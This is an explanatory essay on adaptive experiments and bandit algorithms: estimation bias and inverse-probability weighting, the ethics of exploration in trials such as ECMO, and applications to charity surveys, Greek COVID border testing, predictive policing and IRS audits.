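Public programmes often have to set an amount instead of choosing from a list of options. Progresa, a Mexican programme, paid families whose children attended school, and the payments could vary with a child's circumstances. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (Higbee, 2026) uses a first wave of data to estimate how small changes in such a scheme would affect welfare, then designs a second wave to reduce the uncertainty that matters most for choosing the payments. Applied to Progresa's data, the method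 cut the estimated regret of the final choice by as much as 70%, which meant graduation rates about 1.5 percentage points higher. These gains depend on an economic model of how families respond, and the mathematical guarantee holds only when both waves are large.

### Why adaptive averages are biased

An adaptive experiment can leave each option with a misleading average even when every result is recorded correctly. Suppose a clinic sends text D, which has a true booking rate of 50%, to one patient. If that patient books, the next patient gets D with probability 0.8; otherwise, the probability is 0.2. The clinic then calculates D's average over the patients who received it.

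If the first patient books, the average is 1 when D stops there and 0.75 in expectation when a second patient gets it, or 0.80 overall. If the first patient doesn't book, the corresponding figures are 0 and 0.25, or 0.05 overall. Each start is equally likely, so the expected average is

$$\frac{0.80 + 0.05}{2} = 0.425,$$

well below the true rate of 0.5. A lucky start usually brings more data, which pulls the average back towards the truth. After an unlucky start the algorithm loses interest, and the low average stays as it is. PAD's trial may show a little of this. If its rarely used calls were slightly better than their averages suggest, equal assignment would have done better than 17.15%.

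Picking a winner biases the estimate of its rate upward, an error Esposito and Sautmann call the winner's curse. If three texts all have a true rate of 10% and each goes to 1,000 patients, the highest of the three observed rates will average about 10.8%. This happens even in a fixed trial. A Bayesian analysis needs no special correction for adaptive assignment, but its answers depend on the prior.

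### Inverse-probability weighting

The usual correction is to weight each result by one over the probability that the person would receive that option. With $p_t(a)$ for the probability of assigning option $a$ in round $t$, given everything seen before, and $r_t$ for the reward, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu}(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_t = a\}\,r_t}{p_t(a)}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{a_t = a\}$ is 1 if the person got option $a$ and 0 otherwise. An option that people have a one in five chance of getting appears a fifth as often as it would if everyone got it, but each appearance counts five times, so the two effects cancel.

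In the example with text D, the first patient's result has a weight of 1. The second patient's booking counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 after a success and 1/0.2 = 5 after a failure.

| First patient | Chance that the second gets D | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 80% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Doesn't book | 20% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Expected value | | 0.425 | 0.50 |

The weighted estimate is right on average but can be impossible in a single run. If the first patient doesn't book and the second gets text D and books, the estimate is (0 + 5)/2, a booking rate of 250%. Larger samples usually reduce this error, unless the probabilities become very small. The table shows how this affects an estimate of text B's 12% booking rate from 3,000 patients.

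| Chance of getting B | Patients who get B | Weight per booking | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 1.1 points |
| 1 in 100 | 30 | 100 | 6.3 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 20 points |

If the probability of assigning B is one in a thousand, a single booking adds 33 percentage points to the estimate, and there is a 5% chance that nobody gets B at all. If the probability is zero, there are no results for B to weight. Many adaptive designs therefore keep a minimum probability for every option, as the Jordan experiment did. The clinic must also record each probability when it makes the assignment, because it may be unable to reconstruct it later.

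### When adapting makes estimates more precise

Adapting could also help a researcher who cares only about precision, because the Neyman allocation depends on standard deviations that are unknown at the start. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, studied a design that begins with an equally divided pilot, estimates the standard deviations, and then changes the share assigned to each group. Their estimator subtracts the pilot average from each later result before weighting it, to reduce the damage from small assignment probabilities.

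Adapting beats an equal split when the options' variances differ enough and the pilot is large enough to measure them. In the clinic, the variances are so similar that even with perfect knowledge of them, the Neyman allocation would reduce total squared error by only half a percent. Under a formula that assumes normally distributed rewards, the pilot would need about 600 patients to match an equal split. But if one of three options had a standard deviation three times that of the others, as might happen when the reward is money spent, the Neyman allocation could reduce the error by 24%, and a pilot of 15 people would be enough to match an equal split.

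Lin and colleagues also consider an experimenter who wants both precise estimates and good outcomes for participants. If the objective is a weighted sum of estimation error and average regret, the number of people who should get each inferior option grows in proportion to $N^{2/3}$. Going from 3,000 to 3 million patients would multiply that number by 100, compared with 1,000 under an equal split and less than 2 under logarithmic growth. A simple way to reach this rate is to explore with a probability that shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$ and otherwise follow Thompson sampling.

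An adaptive experiment can't improve results by sending more people to one option when all the options perform equally well. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (Ham, Lindon and colleagues, 2022) describes a Netflix test in Italy on whether to tell people on the sign-up page that they could pay with Postepay, a popular prepaid card. The test ran for about two months with some 125,000 visitors. Netflix used *top-two Thompson sampling*, which keeps testing the two leading options, because it wanted to move people quickly to the page that produced more subscriptions. The estimated effect was −0.33 percentage points, and the data were consistent with no effect. A separate test without adaptation found the same.

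Ham and colleagues analysed the data with inverse-probability weights and a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that remains valid however often managers look at the results. An ordinary test with a 10% false alarm rate, run after every new observation, has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm by the 500th. For the prepaid card, the sequence could have ruled out a gain of five points after about 60,000 visitors.

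In another Netflix test, a new form for entering card details had a fault in the Firefox browser and lowered sign-ups by about 20 points. Netflix ran the test for roughly two weeks on about 30,000 visitors, split equally, but the confidence sequence would have detected the harm before the 70th visitor. A clinic worried mainly about sending a disastrous text might therefore get most of the protection it needs from an equal split with a good stopping rule.

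### Judging a new policy from old logs

The same weights can estimate how a policy that nobody has tried would have performed. This is *off-policy evaluation*. Let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the new policy gives option $a$ to someone with characteristics $x$, and let $p_t(a \mid x)$ be the probability under the system that collected the data. The estimated average reward of the new policy is

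$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{p_t(a_t \mid x_t)}\,r_t.$$

Say the clinic has been sending C to 80% of patients and A and B to 10% each, and now considers sending C to recent visitors and B to lapsed patients. Among 1,500 recent visitors, 1,200 got C and 216 of them booked. Among 1,500 lapsed patients, 150 got B and 27 of them booked. All other results get a weight of zero, because the new policy would never have sent those texts. The estimate is

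$$\frac{216}{0.8} + \frac{27}{0.1} = 270 + 270 = 540 \text{ bookings},$$

compared with the 426 expected from the existing system. The standard error is about 54 bookings, and nearly all of it comes from the 150 lapsed patients.

Choosing the best of many policies also leads to the winner's curse, because chance usually makes the policy that performs best in the logs look better than it is. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, avoid this by repeatedly learning a policy from the data collected so far and testing it only on people who arrive later. Their method estimates how much the best policy in a chosen class would gain over a baseline, such as giving everyone the same option. It gives less weight to data from periods when the bandit explored little, and it works even if several policies tie for best.

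The method allows the smallest assignment probability to shrink as $t^{-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ below 1, but in the worst case, the loss from using a policy learned from $n$ people then falls only as $n^{-(1-\alpha)/2}$. Halving that loss takes four times as many people if the probabilities never shrink, and 16 times as many if they shrink as $t^{-1/2}$. When Whitehouse and colleagues reanalysed the Jordan data, they found generally smaller benefits from personalised help than the original analysis did, but confirmed a benefit for Syrian refugees.

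### Choosing charities to show to donors

A bandit that explores too little can therefore make the data less useful for learning a personalised policy. Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*, when they tried to learn which charity to show to whom. Participants answered questions about themselves and their politics, and then saw one charity. They rated from −10 to 10 how people like them would feel about a $1,000 donation to it. Before the main experiment, the researchers used pilot data to simulate several ways of assigning charities. The table gives the results, in points on the rating scale, for the simulation in which preferences varied most between people.

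| Way of assigning charities | Value of the learned policy | Average regret while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 6.03 | 5.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 5.99 | 4.18 |
| Exploration sampling | 6.03 | 4.33 |
| Top-two Thompson sampling | 6.01 | 4.32 |
| TreeBagging | 6.10 | 4.44 |

The equal split produced a slightly better policy than Thompson sampling or either of the two variants designed to help choose well after the experiment. Exploration sampling trailed by only 0.003 points here and slightly in the other three versions. Athey and colleagues suspect that standard bandits drop options before collecting enough data on how each kind of person responds. The differences are tiny, though, and exploration sampling reduced regret during the experiment by 22%, so adapting in this setting mostly helped the participants rather than the final policy.

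TreeBagging, the researchers' own method, repeatedly draws random samples of past participants and fits a simple decision tree to each. If 30 of 50 trees pick Greenpeace for a new participant, that person starts with a 60% chance of seeing it. The method then applies a minimum probability to every charity, which falls very slowly as the experiment runs. With eight charities, the minimum is still about 8% after 1,500 participants, compared with 12.5% under an equal split. At the end, the researchers learn the final policy using only the four charities that the trees chose most often. In simulations, the method produced a policy about 1% better than an equal split did, with 20% less regret. The researchers tuned the method on the same simulations, so its advantage may be slightly overstated.

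In the main experiment, Greenpeace was the best single charity to show everyone. Showing Planned Parenthood to liberals instead raised their average rating by 7.2%, and showing the National Rifle Association to conservatives raised theirs by 2.6%. To illustrate the gains from personalising, the researchers had left out the Salvation Army, which both groups liked in the pilots. When it was included, none of the personalised policies learned in the second pilot did detectably better than showing it to everyone.

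## Who bears the cost of exploration

A participant who gets an option that currently looks worse helps people who come later. In the charity survey, this participant saw a less appealing charity. In a hospital, getting the worse-looking option can mean a lower chance of survival. Supporters of adaptive experiments often present them as the kinder design. Kasy and Sautmann, in *Adaptive experiments for policy research*, argue that these experiments help researchers act ethically because more participants get the best options. In a VoxDev article, the team that ran the Jordan experiment calls it "ethically unviable" to ignore the welfare of vulnerable people in urgent need.

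### The argument for adapting

The argument has four premises:

1. Results that arrive during an experiment give some indication of which option is better.
2. An experiment that follows these results gives the better option to more participants than an equal split does.
3. Participants are better off when more of them get the better option.
4. Adapting has no side effects that outweigh this gain, such as a longer experiment or a wrong conclusion.

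The first premise is fairly safe, because early results are nearly always somewhat informative. The second is true on average but can fail in a single run. In *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023) simulated trials of two treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%. In the table, a "wrong-way run" is one where the worse treatment got more patients than the better one, by over 10% of all patients in the trial.

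| Method | Successes, 200 patients | Wrong-way runs | Successes, 654 patients | Wrong-way runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 60 | 0% | 196 | 0% |
| Mild tilt (biased coin) | 61 | 0.3% | 199 | 0% |
| Damped Thompson sampling | 63 | 3.8% | 210 | 1.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 13.7% | 220 | 4.2% |
| Everyone on the better treatment | 70 | 0% | 229 | 0% |

The mild tilt, which puts about 54% of patients on the better treatment, almost never goes the wrong way, but it loses most of the extra successes. The risk of going the wrong way shrinks when the treatments differ more. Once the better treatment's success rate passed about 40%, every adaptive method had fewer wrong-way runs than tossing a fair coin for each patient.

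The third premise adds up benefits across the group. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, objects that this abandons the concern for each patient that was supposed to justify adapting. A patient who gets the worse treatment gains nothing when most others get the better one. But before assignment, each patient can expect at least as good a chance of the better treatment as under an equal split, so adapting can benefit individuals as well as the group. The premise also requires a reward that matters to participants, which the six-week survey in Jordan may not have provided.

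The fourth premise causes the most trouble, as a trial in newborn babies showed.

### The ECMO trial

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a patient's blood through a machine that adds oxygen, so that the lungs can rest. By the early 1980s, doctors had used it on dozens of newborns who were close to death, and 28 of the 40 who weighed more than 2 kg had survived. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985), Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues describe the randomised trial that followed at the University of Michigan. They felt they had to randomise, but were reluctant to withhold a potentially life-saving treatment from half the babies.

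The researchers used a rule called *randomised play-the-winner*, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. Each draw decides one baby's treatment, and the ball goes back. If the baby survives, the statistician adds another ball for the same treatment; if the baby dies, the statistician adds one for the other treatment.

The first baby got ECMO and survived, which made the odds 2 to 1 in favour of ECMO. The second got conventional treatment and died, which raised the odds to 3 to 1. The next eight all got ECMO and survived. Randomisation then stopped under a rule fixed in advance, and two more babies got ECMO and survived. In total, all 11 babies given ECMO survived, and the one given conventional treatment died.

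Such a lopsided result was always fairly likely. Suppose ECMO always worked and conventional treatment always failed. Every result would then add an ECMO ball, and the chance that none of the first ten babies got conventional treatment would be

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \cdots \times \frac{10}{11} = \frac{1}{11}.$$

On average, about two of the ten would get conventional treatment, compared with five under an equal split. Bartlett and colleagues later thought they should have started with two or three balls for each treatment.

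The reward was also incomplete, because a baby counted as a success in the urn once its lungs had recovered. Three of the 11 ECMO babies died after leaving hospital. One of them, who had been severely damaged by a brain haemorrhage during treatment, died at 18 months.

Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the trial had proved ECMO's benefit. Doctors and a statistician at two Harvard hospitals disagreed. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, reports that the one baby on conventional treatment had been the sickest in the study, and that another hospital had just described 15 babies who all survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation. The case for ECMO therefore depended heavily on the belief that at least 80% of such babies would die without it.

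The Harvard group ran a second trial. The researchers assigned babies to the two treatments in roughly equal numbers until one group had four deaths, and then gave every later baby the other treatment.

| Trial | Survived on ECMO | Survived on conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 11 of 11 | 0 of 1 |
| Harvard, randomised phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 10 |
| Harvard, after the switch | 19 of 20 | none treated |

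Six of ten babies survived on conventional treatment, compared with only two of 13 in the hospitals' earlier records. The difference could be due to chance or to how the researchers picked those 13 cases, since they had searched the records for a group with high mortality. Either way, the Michigan trial provided almost no evidence of how large ECMO's advantage was.

The statistician Donald Berry replied that the evidence was already ample and that randomising more babies to conventional treatment had been unethical. Ware thought further randomisation became hard to defend only after the first 19 babies, when the probability that ECMO was the worse treatment was about 1% or less. He preferred an abrupt switch to a gradual one because a gradual switch creates a long period in which an occasional baby gets a treatment that looks clearly inferior.

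The Michigan trial picked the right treatment. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* cites a review of four trials in which 77% of babies survived with ECMO and 44% without it. But the Michigan evidence didn't settle the question. Four babies died on conventional treatment in the Harvard trial, and the *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) still described ECMO's value as controversial. By sparing its own participants, the Michigan trial probably shifted some of the risk of testing the treatments to later babies. A larger trial with a less aggressive rule might have spared more babies overall, though nobody can know whether it would have convinced the sceptics.

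Both trials also asked for consent only from parents whose babies were assigned to ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues wanted to spare distraught parents from agreeing to an operation that their baby might not get. As a result, parents of babies on conventional treatment weren't told about an alternative that might have saved their child. Ware admits that this raises difficult questions.

### Objections and replies

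Early participants have worse prospects than late ones. In the Michigan trial, the first baby had a 50% chance of ECMO and the tenth had a 91% chance. This gap is a weak reason to prefer an equal split, because an equal split would have given the tenth baby only a 50% chance without helping the first. People who understand the gap might wait to join, but Sim notes that the sickest patients can't.

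A stronger objection is that adaptive trials may need more participants to produce equally good evidence. An equal split of 200 patients puts 100 on the worse treatment. An adaptive trial that puts 40% of its patients on the worse treatment will expose more than 100 people to it if the trial needs more than 250 patients. Sim thinks the number of people who get the worse treatment matters more than the percentage. But the extra patients would have received some treatment anyway, and if the worse option is the standard one, most of them would have received it outside the trial. A fair comparison therefore has to include everyone with the condition. A trial may enroll a large share of the people with a rare childhood cancer, but almost none of the people with heart disease.

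Adaptive assignment doesn't always weaken the evidence. Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are Outcome-Adaptive Allocation Trials Ethical?*, call equal assignment the most efficient scheme, but Robertson and colleagues point out that the Neyman allocation can be more precise. With success rates of 80% and 90%, the Neyman allocation puts about 57% of patients on the worse treatment. When both rates are below 50%, assigning slightly more patients to the better treatment improves precision.

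Changes over time are a more serious problem. If later patients are healthier, a treatment that happens to be ahead when they join gets most of them and looks better than it is. Robertson and colleagues describe simulations of 100-patient trials in which two treatments were equally good and their success rates rose by 24 percentage points during the trial. The most aggressive adaptive method wrongly declared a difference almost 25% of the time, while a method that only mildly favored the leading treatment stayed close to the intended 5% error rate.

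The last objection concerns *equipoise*, the genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better that usually justifies randomising patients. If early data are strong enough to justify changing a patient's odds for the patient's benefit, it's hard to see why that patient shouldn't just get the treatment that looks better. One reply is that the relevant uncertainty is disagreement among experts, known as *clinical equipoise*. If some competent doctors would still choose treatment B outright, giving a patient a 20% chance of B can't be wrong. Sim finds this persuasive but notes that it also permits an equal split, so it gives no reason to adapt the odds.

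This objection is right that exploration serves later patients. If text C is probably better than text B, sending C is clearly in the next patient's interest, but Thompson sampling still sends B to some patients to benefit later ones. An adaptive experiment is therefore a compromise between present and future patients, and it is misleading to say it puts participants first.

Consent is also harder. Sim expects many participants would struggle to understand odds that change during the trial, or would assume doctors had matched the treatment to their personal needs. Telling each new patient the current odds would also reveal which treatment was ahead, and that could bias the results.

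Hey and Kimmelman conclude that adaptive allocation has no real ethical advantage in two-arm trials. The ethical case for it is stronger with several arms, where experimenters can move people away from clearly poor options and still compare the good ones.

### The FDA's position

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2019 guidance accepts adaptive assignment in drug trials when the statistical analysis accounts for it. In September 2025, the FDA issued a newer draft for comment, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, written with regulators from other countries. The draft gives non-binding recommendations on adaptive assignment, early stopping and other mid-trial changes, and discusses the problems that time trends cause.

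Industry groups want the draft ICH E20 guideline to be more favorable to adaptive trials. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports complaints that companies would have to do more to justify an adaptive design than a conventional one. Berry Consultants, which has a commercial interest in adaptive trials, objects that the draft presents them as likely to provide less information, and asks for a comparison between well-designed trials of both kinds. After the ECMO dispute, asking for a justification seems reasonable, but a fixed design that assigns half its patients to a poor treatment arguably needs one too.

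### When one group explores for another

The cost of exploration can also fall unevenly on different groups. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical navigation service that doesn't know which of two bridges is faster, with 100,000 trips divided among groups of travellers.

| Travellers | Trips | Bridges they can use |
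|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95,000 | Top only |
| Most of the minority | 4,750 | Bottom only |
| Rest of the minority | 250 | Either |

The service can choose a route only for the last 250 travellers. Suppose it uses LinUCB, which adds a larger bonus to options with less data. When it serves everyone, it has about 20 times as much data on the top bridge as on the bottom one, so it tends to send these 250 travellers over the bottom bridge. If it served only the minority, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and would tend to send them over the top one. Serving the majority too therefore makes the minority worse off if the top bridge is faster, and better off if the bottom bridge is faster.

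Raghavan and colleagues call this effect a *group externality*. They prove that the minority's regret stays below a constant in the favourable case but grows with the square root of the number of trips in the unfavourable one. No algorithm can always come close to the better of the two. Everyone who can use both bridges wants the faster one, so this isn't a conflict of interests like the clinic's choice between Tuesday and Saturday.

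The harm in this example is small. The proof uses bridges that are almost equally fast, since a larger difference would be easier to detect. With a million trips, the difference is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 and only about 2,500 travellers have a choice, so they lose at most about 2.5 points in total. The example proves that more data can hurt a group, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. If people's circumstances vary enough, a greedy algorithm almost eliminates the harm.

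### Withholding information to encourage exploration

A clinic decides which text message to send, but a restaurant app can only make recommendations, and its users have no reason to try an uncertain restaurant for the benefit of strangers. Research on *incentivised exploration*, including *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* by Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), studies how a platform can get users to try uncertain options by controlling what it tells them.

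Suppose an app scores two restaurants. Restaurant A is equally likely to deserve a 9 or a 3, and restaurant B a 10 or a 0. Every customer of a restaurant has the same experience. The first customer picks A because its average of 6 beats B's 5, and that visit reveals A's score to the app. If the app then publishes a score of 9 for A, nobody will ever try B, even though B might be a 10.

The app can instead keep the score secret and just recommend a restaurant to the second customer. It recommends B whenever A scored 3, and also with probability $q$ when A scored 9. A customer who knows this rule will follow a recommendation of B as long as

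$$\tfrac{1}{2}(5 - 3) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,(5 - 9) \ge 0, \quad \text{that is, if } q \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Because the app sometimes has a good reason to recommend B, the second customer can't tell when the recommendation is an experiment. With $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the second customer can expect a score of 6, the same as with no app. If the app had published the first customer's score, the second customer could have expected 7.

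The customer in this model may know the general rule, so the app doesn't have to lie about it. But the scheme fails if the app tells customers which recommendations are experiments, and they would need to know that to refuse. Customers agree only because the app withholds information it already has. The app could instead openly pay customers to try B. When A has scored 9, the second customer loses 4 points on average by trying B and each later customer gains half a point, so the gains cover a discount worth 4 points after eight more customers. Raghavan and colleagues add that incentive schemes usually learn less efficiently and depend on assumptions about how people behave.

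### Consent to product experiments

Most online experiments don't ask for specific consent. The best-known dispute concerns *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*, by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014). For a week in January 2012, in a study of 689,003 people, Facebook hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Those who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, by about 0.1 percentage points. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but noted that US rules for federally funded research did not apply to Facebook, a private company.

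Facebook's study at least had a plan that an ethics board could have reviewed. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) argue in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that the debate over that study overlooked the risks created by systems that experiment autonomously. A bandit algorithm adjusts its comparisons as it runs, so nobody can tell users in advance which options they will get or how often.

Public objections to experiments aren't always a good guide to harm. *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. Participants often disapproved of a randomised test of two policies even when they would have accepted either policy for everyone. In one scenario, a hospital compared two ways of reminding staff about safety precautions. *Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) found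 instead that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it. Both findings suggest checking whether each option would be acceptable on its own. The clinic could send any of its three honest texts to every patient without controversy, so it is hard to see how comparing them would wrong anyone.

### Notice, opt-outs and limits

A service can use a general notice to disclose that it experiments, what it measures and what it will never vary, but few people will read the notice, and those who do will learn little about their own case. The DETOUR Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019, would have gone further by requiring large platforms to get informed consent for behavioural experiments and to set up independent review boards.

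Opt-outs protect people who object, but they can make the data less representative. If most lapsed patients opted out of the clinic's experiment, the clinic might never learn that text B works better for them, and would keep sending them text C. People who opt out can also benefit from what the clinic learns from those who stay. This matters little if few people do it, but if everyone who opted out got the current best text, every well-informed patient would have a selfish reason to leave.

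Limits on exploration protect people who never read the notice. The clinic can remove any text it wouldn't be willing to send to everyone, cap the share of exploratory messages, and stop using a text as soon as there is evidence of serious harm. It can also cap how often any one patient gets an exploratory message, since algorithms such as LinUCB explore most on people unlike those already in their data. Stricter caps slow learning, so later patients wait longer for a better text. Sometimes limits are the only protection. For example, a tax authority that audits some compliant taxpayers at random to learn who underpays can't let them opt out.

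## Choosing whom to test or audit

When a bandit algorithm chooses whom to test at a border or audit for taxes, the arms are people or groups of people, and the reward is finding an infection or unpaid tax. Travelers who are chosen have to take a test and isolate until the result arrives, and taxpayers have to prove what they wrote on their returns. This is a heavier burden than receiving a text, as in the clinic's experiment. Many of those chosen have no infection or unpaid tax, and they usually can't refuse.

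### Border tests in Greece

When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it could test only about one arriving household in six. From early August until the end of October, a system called Eva selected whom to test at all 40 of the country's entry points. In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe how they built Eva and report its results.

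Each household filled in a travel form at least a day before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and one member's age group and gender. In August and September, Eva processed about 42,000 forms a day and selected about 17% of arriving households for testing. The selected travelers isolated for one or two days while a laboratory processed their samples.

Eva sorted travellers into *types*. Each country started as one type. Once a week, Eva ran a regression on recent results to find regions riskier than the rest of their country, and made them types of their own. Age and gender never helped, probably because one person filled in the form for a whole family.

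Only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected, so for the average country the raw share of positive tests was a worse estimate of the infection rate than zero. Eva combined the last 14 days of results with a Beta prior estimated from all the countries under the same travel rules. Suppose this prior is Beta(1, 499), with a mean of 0.2%. One positive in 100 tests and 50 in 5,000 are both a raw rate of 1%, but the estimate is 2/600, or 0.33%, in the first case and 51/5,500, or 0.93%, in the second.

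To decide who got the next test, Eva gave each type an *optimistic Gittins index*. With $p$ for the type's unknown infection rate, $\hat{p}$ for the estimate and $\gamma$ for a discount rate, the index is the number $\lambda$ that solves

$$\lambda = (1-\gamma)\,\hat{p} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(p, \lambda)\right].$$

The index is the guaranteed infection rate $\lambda$ at which two options are equally good. One is to take $\lambda$ from the start. The other is to test one traveller of this type, then learn the type's true infection rate, and from then on choose between that rate and $\lambda$. The index is optimistic because one test reveals much less than the true rate. If two types both have an estimated rate of 0.2%, one based on the equivalent of 500 tests and the other on 5,000, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ their indices are about 0.42% and 0.26%, so the next test goes to the type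 with less data.

Eva had to plan each day's 5,000-plus tests before the results from the previous two days were in. An index that changes only when results arrive would keep picking the same type all day, as UCB1 would with the clinic's texts. Eva therefore updated a type as soon as it assigned a test, adding $\hat{p}$ to the first Beta parameter and $1-\hat{p}$ to the second, as if the test had returned a small fraction of a positive result. This leaves the estimate unchanged but reduces the uncertainty, so after 500 such tests the index of the less familiar type falls from 0.42% to 0.35%. If another type now has a higher index, it gets the next test.

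A purely greedy system would have tested only the types of traveller with the highest current estimates. Eva discarded results after about two weeks, so a greedy version would soon have had no recent data on types with moderate infection rates and could have missed a sudden outbreak among them. The designers tuned Eva so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests a fortnight, roughly the number needed to tell a rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. For most of the summer, about 40% of tests went to travellers whom a greedy system would not have tested, which lowered the average estimated infection rate among tested travellers by about 20%.

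Officials had to accept using tests on people who looked fairly safe. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes transparent reasoning as crucial to winning the officials' trust. The team preferred its index to Thompson sampling partly because the index gave each type of person one fixed score that officials could look up.

### What random testing would have found

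Greece originally planned to test travellers at random. Nobody ran that policy alongside Eva, so the researchers estimated its results with inverse-probability weights. For each type of traveller, they multiplied the number of infections Eva found by the ratio of the chance of being tested under random selection to the chance under Eva. The table shows the calculation for an invented airport with 1,000 arrivals and 200 tests.

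| Type | Arrivals | Tested by Eva | Infections found | Weight | Estimate for random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 200 | 120 (60%) | 6 | 20% ÷ 60% | 2 |
| Lower risk | 800 | 80 (10%) | 1 | 20% ÷ 10% | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 7 | | 4 |

The method works because Eva explored every type and chose people at random within each.

The researchers estimated that in August and September random testing would have found 54% as many infected travellers as Eva did, give or take 9 percentage points, which means Eva found about 1.85 times as many. The ratio fell to 1.36 in October, when fewer people arrived and Eva could test almost a third of them, and it would be 1 if there were enough tests for everybody.

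Random testing is a fairly weak competitor. The researchers also simulated policies that used public statistics on each traveller's home country. The best of these used the share of tests there that came back positive, and in peak season it would have found 80% as many infections as Eva. Public data alone would therefore have found almost 1.5 times as many infections as random testing, and Eva found 25% more than that. None of the competitors was a simpler bandit, so the study is good evidence for learning from border tests but provides little evidence on whether the optimistic index was the best way to do it. It also measured how many infected travellers were found, not how many infections were prevented in Greece.

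Officials also used Eva's estimates to help decide which countries' travellers needed a negative test before setting off, but made the final decision themselves. The requirement cut travel from the affected countries by about 39%.

### When only inspected places produce data

Policing shows what can happen without Eva's safeguards. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one police officer who covers two areas. An urn contains a ball for every recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

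Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. In the long run, the patrol goes only to B, but this takes a very long time. If patrols start evenly split, B's recorded crimes would have to grow to about 30 billion times their initial number before B got 90% of patrols.

The starting records are probably a bigger problem in practice. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split depends on the initial records and early luck. An area that starts with more balls gets more patrols, which produce more balls, and no one could tell from the records that the crime rates are the same.

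Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, starting with 609 recorded incidents in one and 7 in the other. Estimates of actual drug use would have justified sending 61% of patrols to the first area. The urn model eventually sent all of them there, even though old records gradually lost influence in this version. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

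The proposed remedy discards some of the crimes patrols find. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, the system drops 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. On average this has the same effect as inverse-probability weighting, and in the simulations it recovered the true ratio of crime rates. It assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both areas, which may not be true.

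This remedy corrects the estimate but doesn't determine where patrols should go. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime. A bandit rewarded for each crime discovered would send every patrol to the area with the 11% rate and have zero regret for doing so. Even with perfect data, someone has to decide whether an area with a slightly higher crime rate should get slightly more patrols or all of them.

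### Auditing for revenue and for an estimate

A tax authority has the same difficulty, because nobody knows what an unaudited taxpayer owes. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore uses targeted audits to find unpaid tax and a much smaller programme of random audits, about 15,000 a year when researchers described it, to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. The IRS also uses the random audits to train one of its main risk-scoring systems. This keeps that system out of the feedback loop, but the random audits subject many compliant taxpayers to an almost line-by-line examination.

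Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate how much goes unpaid overall. They treated the returns randomly audited from 2006 to 2014 as the full population of taxpayers, because the correct result for each was already known. For each year, an algorithm chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit, using 500 pieces of information about each. The reward was the extra tax that the audit had found. Results arrived a year late, so the first two years' choices were random.

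Their own method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, makes each year's choices as follows:

1. A model trained on completed audits predicts the extra tax from every new return.
2. The algorithm can reserve some audits for the returns with the highest predictions.
3. It converts the other predictions into scores, using a curve whose steepness the designers set. A steep curve favours high predictions heavily, while a flat one treats returns almost equally.
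4. It groups returns with similar scores into bins.
5. Each bin gets a probability in proportion to its average score. Designers can set a minimum so that no bin is neglected.
6. For each remaining audit, the algorithm draws a bin and then picks a return at random from it.
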